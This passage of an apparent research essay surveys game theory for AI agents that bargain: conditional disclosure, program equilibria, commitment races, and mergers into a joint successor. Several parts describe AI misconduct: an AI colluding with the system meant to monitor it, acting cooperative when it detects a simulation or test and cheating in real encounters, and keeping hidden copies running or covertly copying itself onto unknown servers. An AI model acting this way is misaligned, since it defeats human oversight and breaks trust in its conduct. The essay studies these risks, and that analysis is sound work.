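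The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The agents must share a prior about one another's types and know how the payoffs depend on everyone's type. Each must be able to prove its exact type. They must also trust a common source of random numbers so that they can coordinate when the plan involves chance. Their devices must be readable and binding.

### Showing everything or only part

B wouldn't need to make its disclosure conditional if it could prove its strength without revealing its weak point. The sealed test described earlier, which releases only a score, might allow this. Whether an agent needs to set conditions therefore depends partly on how selectively it can reveal what it knows.

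DiGiovanni and Clifton compare the possibilities for agents that can already make conditional commitments. Every deal in the table must also be feasible and interim individually rational.

| | Agent can reveal everything or nothing | Agent can also reveal a part |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional disclosure | Enough if all information comes out, or if no type would gain by lying | Enough if no type would gain by lying about what remains hidden |
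| Conditional disclosure | Enough for any deal | Enough for any deal |

Partial disclosure doesn't always solve the problem, because an agent may prefer to hide some of what it could prove. DiGiovanni and Clifton imagine a village whose warriors camp on a mountain and are tougher the higher up they camp. The village could prove how tough they are, but that would show an attacker how high up to land its paratroopers, and the village wants them to land as far from the warriors as possible. Villages with weaker warriors stay silent so that the paratroopers will aim too high. Some of these villages end up fighting even though both sides would have preferred a deal.

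Another of their examples, an all-pay auction, resembles an arms race. Two firms bid for a prize and both pay their bids, but only the higher bidder wins. The prize is worth a different amount to each firm, and each amount is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses how much it values the prize, and each bids half the square of its value. A firm that values the prize at 0.8 bids 0.32 and expects a net gain of 0.32. On average, the two bids together use up half of what the prize is worth to the winner.

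With conditional disclosure, the firms could reveal their values and agree that the one with the higher value wins with a tiny bid while the other bids nothing. The firm that values the prize at 0.8 would then expect to gain almost 0.64. The firms couldn't achieve this by just stating their values, because each would exaggerate. Bidding nothing and tossing a coin would require no disclosure, but half the time the prize would go to the firm that values it less.

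### Programs that read each other

The commitment devices in the theorem are abstract, but computer programs could play the same role. In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing an action. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) used this idea to solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

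*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies program games played by language models. With its payoffs, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a player that defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player that switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1. Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for program games without private information. Under this theorem, the players can reach any payoffs they could produce by their own choices, provided each gets at least what it could secure against the others' harshest punishment.

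These equilibria are fragile. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that two slightly different versions of Tennenholtz's program will defect against each other. Strangers are very unlikely to write identical programs.

One alternative is a program that cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier theorem showing that two copies of such a program cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each needs a proof about the other before it can act. However, Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible.

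Simulation avoids the need for proofs. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. If both players submit this program, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on. Without ε, the chain would never end. If ε is 1%, the chain ends after about 100 simulations on average, when one copy cooperates without simulating. The copy that simulated it then cooperates too, and so does every earlier copy. Against this program, one that always defects gets cooperation 1% of the time and averages a payoff of 1.04, far below the 3 it could have had by cooperating.

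Two programs can cooperate in this way without having identical source code, but their designers must still account for each other's methods. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes a program that tries to exploit players that always cooperate. It cooperates only with programs that it can prove would defect against a program that always defects. Oesterheld's program occasionally cooperates even with a program that always defects, so it can pass this test only if the test requires defection with high probability rather than certainty.

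### How a program can disclose conditionally

DiGiovanni and Clifton extend Oesterheld's program to agents with secrets. Their program can output both whether it will disclose its secrets and what it will do. In their version, an agent cooperates by playing its part of the agreed plan, such as dividing the resource by the odds and leaving the weak point alone.

To decide what to do, B's program first runs A's program to check whether A would disclose its own private information. If A would not, B's program punishes A. Otherwise, it runs A's program again to check whether A would cooperate, and cooperates only if A would. B's program uses the same two checks to decide whether to disclose B's private information, and discloses it only if A passes both. In the weak-point example, A has no private information, so the only check that matters is whether A would cooperate.

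A's program makes the same checks on B's, so the two would simulate each other forever. To prevent this, each program has a small probability, again ε, of disclosing and cooperating without checking. But an agent can't divide a resource by the odds without the other's disclosure, so the programs read a shared random number at each level of simulation, which makes all copies at that level skip their checks together. The simulation is certain to end once this happens at two levels in a row.

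An unfamiliar program might still keep the simulation going. To prevent this, DiGiovanni and Clifton's program runs a shortened version of the other program's disclosure routine when the next level is about to skip its checks. The shortened version stops if it calls another program, so DiGiovanni and Clifton's program occasionally punishes an agent that would have cooperated.

The program must also be unable to detect whether another program is simulating it. Otherwise, it could cooperate in simulations to win the other program's trust and then cheat in the real encounter. DiGiovanni and Clifton let a program read the random numbers for its own level of simulation and the next one, but give it no information about how deep its level is. As described earlier, language models can often recognise when someone is testing them, so it could be hard to hide a simulation from them.

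A cheater can exploit occasional unconditional cooperation. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that the cheater's expected gain is at most the largest payoff in the game multiplied by [1/(1 − ε)² − 1]. If the largest payoff is 100 and ε is 1%, the limit is about 2, but the shared numbers take about 10,000 levels, on average, to fall below ε twice in a row. Raising ε to 10% reduces the average to 110 levels but increases the limit to about 23.5. The number of program calls can also grow exponentially with the number of levels, so lowering ε to make the program safer could require far more computation.

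Even a 1% chance of unconditional disclosure could be too high if the secret would decide the whole conflict. In the weak-point example, B would lose only 15 if A learned the location, so a 1% risk means an expected loss of 0.15. If A could use the same information to destroy B, B might refuse to run the program.

### What conditional disclosure requires in practice

DiGiovanni and Clifton present their theorem as an ideal standard and say that neither human institutions nor AI systems have the transparency and commitment abilities it requires. In the published version, *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), they add that how to implement their program in machine learning is an open question, though they believe neural networks could replace its hand-written decisions. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly objects that revealing strategies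 or source code may be impractical, and that different agents' commitments may be incompatible.

Partial transparency may still be useful. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that receive only partial information about each other, as an agent might if it could question another model but not see its weights. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and led to more cooperation when successful programs spread through a population. The experiments don't include an agent that fears revealing a secret. Duclaux and colleagues also worry that such cooperation could be collusion, for instance between an AI system and the one meant to monitor it.

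Even with perfect transparency, the theorem doesn't tell the agents which equilibrium to choose. Suppose A's device offers 65 to a strong B and 25 to a weak one, while B's device requires 70 and 30. Both plans are better for everyone than no disclosure, but the devices don't match, so each agent punishes the other. Some equilibria can also leave an agent worse off than if neither had a commitment device. A strong B's minimum is 52.5, so an equilibrium could give it only 55, when it would get 60 without the devices. B would accept 55 because A had bound itself to a punishment that A would otherwise have no reason to carry out.

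A request for conditional disclosure can itself reveal information. In the forum debate about two superintelligences, one participant suggested that A could claim a hidden advantage, agree with B on a procedure for checking it, and have B promise a larger share if the check succeeds. Another replied that telling B the advantage exists might help B counter it. The advantage might also be a way to cheat on such promises. If B has to reveal its source code to make its promise believable, it may give up secrets of its own.

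In the weak-point example, A already knows that B has a weak point in one of two places, so B reveals nothing by asking A not to attack it. A real agent, however, might have to tell the other what not to exploit. The request would also reveal something about B's strength if only strong agents made it. In the theorem, every type submits the same device, so the request doesn't reveal which type B is. An agent could try to achieve this in practice by making the same broad request whether or not it has anything to hide.

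Sharing source code creates a similar problem, because an agent that reads it may find the other's secrets before any condition applies. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code that makes decisions separate from the code that holds private information, so that an agent can show one without the other. That separation would be difficult for an agent that consists of one large neural network. Agents could also send copies of themselves to inspect each other in a sealed environment, as described earlier.

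### When the ability to disclose does harm

Unraveling can hurt an agent even when its proof uses no resources and exposes no weak point. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an attacker faces a defender that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An AI adviser knows which it is, wants to help the defender and can publicly prove what it knows. A defender that could prove its own strength would be in the same position.

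| Attacker's choice | Payoffs if the defender is strong | Payoffs if the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | Defender 0, attacker −2 | Defender −10, attacker 3 |
| Minor attack | Defender 2, attacker 1 | Defender 2, attacker 2 |
| No attack | Defender 3, attacker 2 | Defender 3, attacker 0 |

If nobody can disclose anything, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor attack and 1 from no attack. It makes a minor attack, and the defender gets 2 whether it is strong or weak.

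Once disclosure is possible, the adviser will prove that a strong defender is strong, since this prevents the attack and raises the defender's payoff to 3. The attacker then knows that a silent defender is weak, so it makes a major attack, which leaves the weak defender with −10. On average, the ability to disclose lowers the defender's payoff from 2 to −3.5.

Mattsson and colleagues point out that the adviser could avoid this loss by committing to stay silent. It has to commit before it learns the defender's strength, because afterwards it will want to disclose good news. The attacker also has to believe the commitment.

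Better information can hurt the defender even if the attacker never sees it. In another example, the defender can guess which of two equally likely states is true, but it loses so much from a wrong guess that it doesn't guess without advice. The attacker responds with an action that leaves the defender with a payoff of 3. If an adviser can privately tell the defender the true state, the attacker expects a correct guess and switches to a different action, and the defender gets only 2.

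The harm can sometimes be avoided. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies games in which the informed side does not prefer the other side to know everything. In some equilibria, the informed side can do worse than if it had no evidence to disclose, but in others it does as well as it could by committing to a disclosure policy in advance.

Conditional disclosure could also help in the example with the strong and weak defenders. Suppose the attacker binds itself not to attack a strong defender and to make only a minor attack on a weak one, and the defender then reveals its type. A strong defender gets 3, a weak one gets 2, and the attacker gets 2, which is more than the 1.5 it averages when nobody can disclose. But if strong defenders will prove their strength anyway, the attacker can refuse the deal, attack whoever stays silent and average 2.5. So the deal works only if even a strong defender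 has bound itself to stay silent when the attacker refuses.

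## Commitments made before the agents know each other

The defender in the last example had to bind itself early to make a deal possible. An agent may also bind itself early to get a larger share.

Suppose two drivers are playing Chicken. A driver that goes straight while the other swerves gets 0, the one that swerves gets −1, and a crash gives both −10. If one driver throws its steering wheel out of the window and the other sees this, the other can only choose between losing 1 and losing 10, so it swerves. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

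Early commitment can have the same effects when A and B contest the resource worth 100. A fight is worth 50 to A and 30 to B. If A commits first, it can demand 69, and B will accept 31. If B commits first, it can demand 49 and leave A with 51. Either agent therefore gets 18 more by committing first than by committing second. But if each commits to its demand before hearing from the other, the demands add up to 118 and the agents fight.

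### The argument for a commitment race

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that this incentive could drive AI systems into disastrous commitments. The argument has six steps:

1. Some agents are consequentialists in a narrow sense. They choose actions only for their expected consequences, and don't care whether someone's past malice created the options they now face.
2. Such an agent will threaten another if it expects the other to give in and not retaliate.
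3. It will also give in to a credible threat, unless it expects this to attract too many further threats.
4. Whichever agent commits first can therefore largely control what the other does.
5. Each agent wants to commit before the other, even though it would make a wiser commitment after more thought.
6. Agents that commit in ignorance of each other may lock in an outcome that is terrible for both.

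"First" here refers to the order in which the agents learn about each other, not to clock time. Suppose B simulates A on Monday and predicts that A will bind itself on Friday to demanding 69, so B settles for 31 on Tuesday. B acted earlier, but A won the race because B's choice depended on A's commitment, which A made without regard to what B chose. An agent can therefore lose by thinking too much about the other, since it may predict the other's commitment and give way to it. Agents that can predict each other well enough could even race to commit without being in contact.

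Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash solution gives, while the other sets the limit by the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they can't avoid war. In the earlier pie example, the demands under these two rules added up to less than 5% more than the whole pie.

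Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents, who would weigh the benefits of further thought, would commit too early, when they knew less, because of the incentive to be first. People seldom ruin each other in this way, but an AI might be able to make an unbreakable commitment by changing its code, prove that it had done so, and be harder to retaliate against. Kokotajlo doesn't claim that disastrous commitments are the default and isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

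Capable agents may not be consequentialists in this narrow sense. An agent could use the method described earlier, accepting unfair demands just rarely enough to make them unprofitable. But this deters only opponents that adjust their demands to the agent's policy. An opponent that has already committed to an unfair demand, because it expected most agents to yield, can't adjust, so the two will sometimes fight.

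### What agents can do before they bargain

DiGiovanni's June 2026 model divides an encounter at a time T, the first moment when both agents know exactly which program the other has committed to. T depends on when the agents choose their programs and verify each other's, so it needn't be a deadline set from outside.

After T, the programs bargain by reporting what each side demands and what it will do if bargaining fails. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly. If both sides commit to incompatible demands, each agent takes its outside option, which may be to fight or to leave the resource alone.

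Unlike a driver without a steering wheel, a program can make its commitment conditional on what the other program would do. For example, A's program might demand everything if it can prove that B's program would eventually accept, and otherwise insist on at least half.

Before T, an agent has three kinds of action available at any moment:

- **Commit, fully or partly.** A partial commitment restricts which program the agent can choose later. For instance, the agent might rule out any program that accepts less than half, or hand its remaining decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory.
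- **Open or close an information channel.** The channel might be a server, trusted by both sides, through which each can learn what the other has committed to.
- **Prepare.** The agent might think for longer, or develop better ways to make and verify commitments.

An agent might combine these by making a simple partial commitment now and choosing its full program once it can prove something more complicated.

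Under the model's assumptions, every commitment is fully credible and the agents have no private information about their goals or strength, but neither knows what the other will demand. Two agents could therefore compare their goals, capabilities and power completely and honestly and still end up in a commitment race. DiGiovanni accepts that real agents will have private information, but doesn't expect this to change which remedies are most promising.

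The model also includes only two agents, so it doesn't explicitly account for reputation. Kokotajlo thinks reputation usually discourages threats, so the model may exaggerate the danger for agents that expect to deal with many others.

### Why an agent might refuse to look

In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni explains why B might prefer to choose its program without knowing what A's program will demand, even though it seems obvious that B should find out first.

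Suppose A has registered its program on the trusted server. If B reads that program before committing, B probably intends to adjust its demand to A's. A therefore has reason to include a clause that demands more from an agent that has read the program. If A can't write such a clause, it can watch the server and commit to a high demand once B has read the program.

Suppose B expects A to demand 69 if B looks at A's program. Looking then gives B 31 for certain. If B instead commits to demanding 40 without looking, it gets 40 if A's program leaves it that much, and otherwise 30 from a fight. B does better by not looking if it thinks the demands have more than a 10% chance of being compatible. If the chance is 50%, B's expected payoff is 35, but the agents fight half the time.

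A higher demand in the clause makes B more likely to commit without looking. If that demand were only 65, B would get 35 by looking, so it would prefer to commit blindly only if it were more than 50% confident that the demands were compatible.

B could try a program that starts with a high demand and lowers it if the two demands clash. But A can include a clause that demands more from such programs, so B has the same reason to avoid using one.

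Two agents could settle on a fair demand without communicating if each knew that the other would make the same choice for the same reasons. They can't count on this, because even agents that share a decision theory may model the situation differently or find different evidence important.

An agent might also stop receiving messages to protect a plan it can't yet prove it will follow. Suppose A wants to adopt a conditional program but needs another week to make it credible. B could use that week to bind itself to a high demand, but this benefits B only if A hears about it and gives way. If A visibly stops listening until its own program is ready, B has less reason to commit early. A driver in Chicken could do the same by wearing a blindfold, since the other driver can't influence them by throwing out a steering wheel if they can't see it happen. But B may stop listening too, and then each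 agent would have to choose without knowing what the other has committed to.

DiGiovanni concludes that the ability to inspect programs and make conditional commitments doesn't guarantee compatible demands, but not that clashes are inevitable or that rational agents must risk them.

### Why the model doesn't assume equilibrium

Bargaining theorists usually predict that agents will play an equilibrium, which requires the agents to have correct expectations about each other. In DiGiovanni's model, agents have a reason not to form correct expectations, because an agent that learns enough to reach an equilibrium may end up in one that is worse for it.

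DiGiovanni argues that B's past behaviour may be a poor guide to B's program, because B's past choices depended on what it believed about others at the time. B has probably changed those beliefs since, and the stakes may have been much lower then. A also can't rely on asking what it would do in B's place. Rational agents may fall into several clusters that reason differently, and this method would work only for agents in A's own cluster. A might therefore predict another copy of its own model quite well and an agent from a different developer badly.

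DiGiovanni proposes asking what each agent would plausibly believe about the other, and which action would look best given those beliefs. This seems more realistic for a first meeting, but it gives fewer definite predictions. In the example above, B's decision to look depended on whether it thought the chance of compatible demands was above 10%, and the theory doesn't determine that estimate.

The folk theorem for conditional disclosure is also less reassuring if we don't assume equilibrium, because two agents that don't know each other might never reach any of the equilibria it describes.

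### Is there any need to hurry?

The April 2025 forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that artificial superintelligences (ASIs) would not really be under time pressure, because each can decide when to read the other's commitment. An agent has to commit before it reads, but it can think for as long as it likes first, provided its thinking stays simple enough for others to simulate it and read what it has committed to.

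The agents would still be choosing without knowing each other, so the post adds a rule for limiting the damage. Suppose each agent commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each also commits to destroying whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If they start with 50% each, each keeps 47% after all the penalties, so they lose 6% of the pie instead of all of it.

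The second penalty discourages excessive demands. Without it, an agent could demand 70% at no risk. It would get 70% from a partner that asked for only 30%, and with a tougher partner it would still get as much as if it had made a modest demand.

The rule works much better for small clashes than for large ones. If both sides demanded 60% and applied the rule in the same way, each would keep only 20%. If both demanded two-thirds or more, nothing would be left. The agents must also be able to punish in small amounts, which may not be possible if the alternative to a deal is war.

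The post's author soon found a more serious objection to the claim that agents need not hurry to commit. An agent might add an exception to its policy so that it yields to any opponent that bound itself before it could have known about the exception. This seems harmless, because the exception can't encourage opponents who know about it to commit, and it avoids fights with opponents that can no longer back down. But if agents reason this way, those that commit early and in ignorance win, so agents again have a reason to rush. The author also came to doubt that an agent could think carefully about its own commitment without accidentally predicting the other's. Four days after posting, the author described the flaw as potentially fatal, and now defends only the narrower claim that the penalty rule can stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

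### Giving commitments time to bind

The 2023 forum post *Boomerang* proposes a protocol that lets agents take back a hasty commitment. The agents commit through a shared system, perhaps a blockchain or a powerful international body, that records when each commitment arrived. Every commitment stays tentative for a fixed period. Before the period ends, the agent submits a hash of its decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, which fixes the decision without revealing it. Only the agent that committed later can make its decision depend on the other's.

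In a game of Chicken with a one-minute delay, the protocol might work like this:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:01 | A tentatively commits to going straight. |
| 0:02 | B hasn't yet seen A's commitment and makes the same one. |
| 0:53 | B submits a hidden decision to cancel its commitment if A keeps its own. |
| 0:55 | A submits a hidden decision to keep its commitment. |
| 1:04–1:07 | Both reveal their decisions. A's commitment binds, B's lapses, and B swerves. |

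If A could prove early that it would never cancel, the agents would race to offer that proof. The protocol therefore lets anyone cancel the commitment if they learn an agent's decision too soon.

Another rule allows bargaining by letting the earlier agent's decision depend on a later offer. In the post's version of the game, going straight is worth 10 to A, and B loses 20 by swerving because it ruins the paint on B's car. B could offer to stop, declare A the braver driver and pay A 1, if A stops too. A would then get 11 and B would lose only 1.

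One commenter objected that an agent able to commit first would rather make an irrevocable commitment outside the protocol. Another replied that the first agent loses nothing, because its commitment binds before the second agent's does. This is true if both agents use the protocol. But if A commits tentatively and B then binds itself irrevocably outside the protocol, A has given B an extra minute to win. According to the post, the protocol does need nearly everyone to use it, and this is the hardest part. An agent might also get round the secrecy rule by announcing its decision and having a reliable proxy submit it.

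Even if every agent adopted it, the protocol would mainly help when news of the first commitment arrives too late. It would help little if an agent had deliberately stopped listening or had modified itself years before the meeting. It also ranks commitments by clock time, but Kokotajlo's race depends on the order in which agents learn things.

### Do updateless agents avoid the race?

An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything. If that policy is to resist a certain demand, the agent will still resist after seeing that the other agent has committed to it. Learning about the other's commitment therefore doesn't weaken the agent's position, so the agent seems to have no reason to hurry to commit or to avoid information.

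Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, illustrate this with a game of Chicken using the payoffs at the start of this section. The first driver perfectly predicts the second, and the second sees the first driver's move before making its own. An ordinary second driver will swerve if it sees the first go straight. The first driver predicts this and goes straight, so the second gets −1. An updateless second driver would have chosen in advance to go straight whatever it saw. The first driver predicts this too and swerves, so the second gets 0.

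But the first driver may be updateless too. If each agent's starting beliefs imply that it would lose by responding to the other's demand, neither will respond, even after reading each other's policies. They are effectively back in a game where both move at once, and they may crash if each started out expecting the other to yield. Kokotajlo adds that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents have an incentive to do it as soon as possible.

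An agent that becomes updateless early may also have overlooked something important. Suppose some drivers go straight whatever anyone else does, and the second driver never considered this. If its policy is to always go straight, it will crash into any such driver it meets. If the probability of meeting one is p, the policy gives it −10p on average. Swerving whenever the other driver goes straight gives it −1, which is better if p is above 10%.

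Macé and colleagues propose that when an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it should work out what its starting beliefs ought to have been, then follow the best policy still available according to those beliefs. If the second driver decides it should have given stubborn drivers a probability of 50%, it will swerve and get −1 instead of an average of −5.

This open-mindedness makes the agent exploitable. A normal first driver can go straight on purpose, so that the second realizes the first might be stubborn and swerves. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the best policy by its revised beliefs and avoid this kind of exploitation, and they would rather accept some exploitation. Their proposal can correct a commitment made without considering some possibility, but it doesn't help two agents that considered every possibility and still chose incompatible demands.

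### Looking and committing at a first meeting

Before looking at A's program, B should ask whether A could respond by demanding more. If A has already fixed its demand, or can't tell whether B has looked, B loses nothing by looking.

The case for staying blind also applies only to some kinds of information. DiGiovanni's model assumes that A's goals and strength are already known, so it gives B no reason to refuse evidence about them. DiGiovanni also sees no clear reason why B should expect to lose by learning some facts about A's program, such as that A has offered to take part in a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how they bargain that leaves neither worse off.

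A can make it safe for B to look by binding itself to demand 60 whether or not B does. B can then look, accept 40 and avoid a fight. Without the promise, A would get 69 if B looked anyway, but would average only 55 if B stayed blind and their demands clashed half the time. With these numbers, A gains from the promise if B would otherwise be less than about 36% likely to look. A has to prove that it is bound before B decides whether to look, which is impossible if B has closed every channel.

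Early commitments are safer if they leave most of the bargain open. If B commits to refusing anything below 35, it will clash only with an A that insists on more than 65. If B refuses anything below 45, it will also clash with an A that insists on the Nash share of 60. A lower minimum protects B less, but it makes a clash less likely when B doesn't yet know what A considers fair. B could also commit to accepting any of several standards of fairness, as in the experiments with the two concerts, but a less flexible partner might exploit this.

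Committing to a way of making decisions can be riskier than it looks. If A hands its decisions to a successor whose decision theory rules out responding to the other side's demands, A may have made conflict unavoidable, even though it never demanded a specific share of what is at stake.

An agent that has to commit early can also specify what would reopen the commitment, such as evidence of a kind of opponent it had never considered. Other agents may exploit this exception. In the game of Chicken, however, the agent loses 1 point if it is exploited and 10 if it crashes, so the exception is worth having unless exploiters are far more common than stubborn drivers.

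An early promise to punish bullies is particularly dangerous if the punishment has no limit. Kokotajlo's two AIs went to war because their definitions of bullying differed slightly. Under the penalty rule for dividing a pie, a disagreement of that size would have made them lose only a small part of what they were fighting over.

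## Treaty, trade or merger: agreements that hold

Two agents whose demands are compatible still need a deal that both will keep once it stops suiting one of them. Wei Dai gave an example in a forum debate about how easily AIs could coordinate. A would win a war against B with probability 0.9, and the war would cost each side $1 trillion. They could avoid that cost by rolling a ten-sided die, with A taking over B unless the die shows a ten. But if it shows a ten, A can still go to war, and will still win with probability 0.9. B's overall chance of being taken over under the deal is therefore 0.99 (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9). If B values its independence at more than $10 trillion, it would do better to fight at the start than to agree to the roll.

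B could instead surrender if A compensated it for giving up its 10% chance. But once A had taken over B, A could take the compensation back.

### When strength shifts after the deal

The die fails because A is strong enough to ignore the result. A treaty can fail for the same reason if one side grows stronger after signing it. This is why B attacked at once in the earlier example, where a resource yielded 100 in each of ten periods and A's chance of winning was about to rise from 0.6 to 0.7.

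Sometimes the deal itself shifts the balance of power. Powell cites Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in 1967, territories whose fate affected both sides' future bargaining power. Computing power is a similar asset for AI agents. If B settles a dispute by giving A some of its servers, A can use them to press its next demand.

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state doesn't calm its rival by limiting its own future strength, as states often do, for instance by creating demilitarised zones or abandoning weapons programmes. In the ten-period example, B expects 390 from fighting at once. If A could cap its later chance of winning at 0.65, B could get up to 405 by waiting, instead of 360, so the agents could make a deal. A could then get up to 610, compared with 590 from fighting. Any cap below two-thirds would make a deal possible.

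A cap is useful only if B can see that A is keeping to it. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes a result by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro. If a rival can fully observe a military investment that takes time to pay off, the threat of attack will deter the investment, so preventive war requires some uncertainty about whether power is shifting. An AI agent might copy itself onto servers its rival doesn't know about and gain strength almost at once. The rival could then neither observe the investment nor respond in time.

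Even a stable treaty may take too many resources to guard. Powell notes that states may prefer to fight if deterring each other indefinitely would take more resources than trying to eliminate the threat. Suppose A's chance of winning stays at 0.6, but each agent must use 2 units of resources per period to guard its share. Over ten periods, each would use 20 units to keep the peace, while one decisive fight would use 10 units each. Both would rather fight, although they agree on the odds and neither is growing stronger.

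### Splitting, trading or merging

The agents could divide the resource and leave each other alone, but each would then have to guard its share. They could keep trading, which lets each specialise but gives them more promises to enforce. They could also merge, an option that Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares with what companies do when they want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Companies that merge avoid some of these costs but have higher agency costs, which arise when the people running an organisation pursue their own interests instead of its owners'.

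Dai argues that AIs could merge without these agency costs. Two AIs would build a third that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. The original AIs would have to verify its goals only once, while building it. Dai thinks this would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running, and concludes that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

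AIs that couldn't merge might each adopt the same combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that everyone had changed. Dai notes that this process might stop when only two groups were left, because no third party would remain. Two agents meeting alone would have this problem from the start.

Forum writers call such a merger a values handshake: two agents agree to hand their resources to a successor that pursues a weighted mix of their goals. The blogger Scott Alexander imagines one AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks. If both agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war, they could rewrite themselves as an AI that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Neither would risk being wiped out, or winning but being left too weak to resist someone else. They would also avoid whatever a losing superintelligence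 might do to spite its conqueror.

A treaty that divided the universe would also have these advantages, if it held. Alexander claims that merging has two further advantages. The merged AI could put every resource to its best use without having to trade, and it would present a united front to any third party.

Suppose there are 100 star systems. Half can each produce two units of paperclips or one of thumbtacks, and the other half one unit of paperclips or two of thumbtacks. If the paperclip AI takes 60% of each kind and the thumbtack AI takes the rest, they produce 90 units of paperclips and 60 of thumbtacks. A merged AI that used each system for what it did best would produce 100 of each. But the two AIs could get the same result by trading, if the paperclip AI gave up its 30 systems that are better for thumbtacks in exchange for the other's 20 that are better for paperclips. The benefit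 of merging over trading therefore depends on how many resources the AIs would need to negotiate such swaps and to guard against each other afterwards.

### Building the successor

In the forum debate about two superintelligences, the participant who expected them to skip the arms race described a four-step merger. An agent could try to cheat at any step.

| Step | How an agent might cheat |
|---|---|
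| The agents bargain over the design of a joint AI. | Exaggerate its strength, or propose a design with a flaw that only it knows about |
| They build the joint AI in a place that both can monitor. | Tamper with the hardware or the data |
| They gradually transfer all their resources to it. | Keep some resources hidden, or stop once the other has handed over more |
| Both original AIs shut down. | Stay on after the other has gone, or leave a hidden copy running |

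One participant argued that neither agent has to prove it is rational or honest, because they can design the process so that any deviation helps the other side. The other replied that a simultaneous shutdown was an obvious opportunity to defect, and that in business almost every deal had involved some cheating, each time of a new kind. In the debate about coordination, another objector pointed out that code that can copy itself anywhere is hard to punish, so it may be able to break agreements more easily than people can.

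Transferring resources gradually limits how much an agent can lose to a cheat. If each agent hands over 1% of its resources at a time and stops as soon as the other does, it can lose no more than about 1%. This doesn't work for things an agent can't hand over in pieces, such as a legal privilege.

Dai suggested a more general safeguard. The agents could program the successor so that if only one of them transferred all its resources, the successor would act exactly as that agent would. It would carry out their compromise only if both transferred everything. A could then safely go first, because the successor would use A's resources as A would until B followed. But this works only if the successor can tell whether a transfer is complete. If B kept a secret reserve or a hidden copy, the successor would start carrying out the compromise while B could still attack it.

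Verifying the successor's goals may also be harder than Dai expected. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI has reason to fear systems more capable than itself, even those produced by its own self-improvement. Most of the arguments come from the literature on the risks AI poses to people, and they seem to apply equally to two agents building a joint successor, which would have to be capable enough to manage everything they owned. Salib accepts that some AIs might solve the alignment problem (making a system pursue the goals its makers intend) and then be able to improve themselves safely.

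A and B could at least watch the successor being built and test it in a sealed environment before giving it any resources. B can't do this with A, since A already exists and may show B a doctored copy. So Dai seems right that a successor is easier to verify than a stranger, but this doesn't mean either agent could verify it well enough to justify shutting itself down.

In theory, merging is also no more powerful than the program games described earlier. Two participants in a forum discussion of Dai's proposal considered agents that each submit a joint plan and a fallback to a machine, which carries out the joint plan if both submitted the same one and the fallbacks if they didn't. They found that the agents could reach the same outcomes as in Tennenholtz's folk theorem. A merger can therefore replace the courts that would enforce a contract, but the agents still have to bargain over what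 the successor will do.

### Weights and shares

The simplest way to make a "60–40 mix" of two goals is to multiply each agent's utility by a weight and add the results. Suppose the 100 star systems are now all alike, and each can produce one unit of either paperclips or thumbtacks. If the merged AI gives paperclips a weight of 0.6 and thumbtacks 0.4, it gets 0.6 from each system that makes paperclips and 0.4 from each that makes thumbtacks, so it will make only paperclips. The thumbtack AI, which could have had a 40% chance of winning a war, gets nothing, so it would never agree.

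Equal weights wouldn't settle the most important question, how to divide the systems, because the merged AI would have no preference between divisions. No pair of weights makes it prefer a 60–40 division.

The weighted sum works better if both agents have diminishing returns. If each agent's utility is the square root of the number of systems used for its goal, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 lead to about 69 systems for paperclips and 31 for thumbtacks. To get a 60–40 division, the agents would have to use weights of about 0.55 and 0.45. They would need to know each other's utility functions quite precisely before choosing the weights.

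Dai (2008) gives a harder case in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*. One AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other wants at least 60% of it to become staples. At most one of them can succeed, and they could both fail, for instance by fighting a ruinous war or by converting half the accessible universe each.

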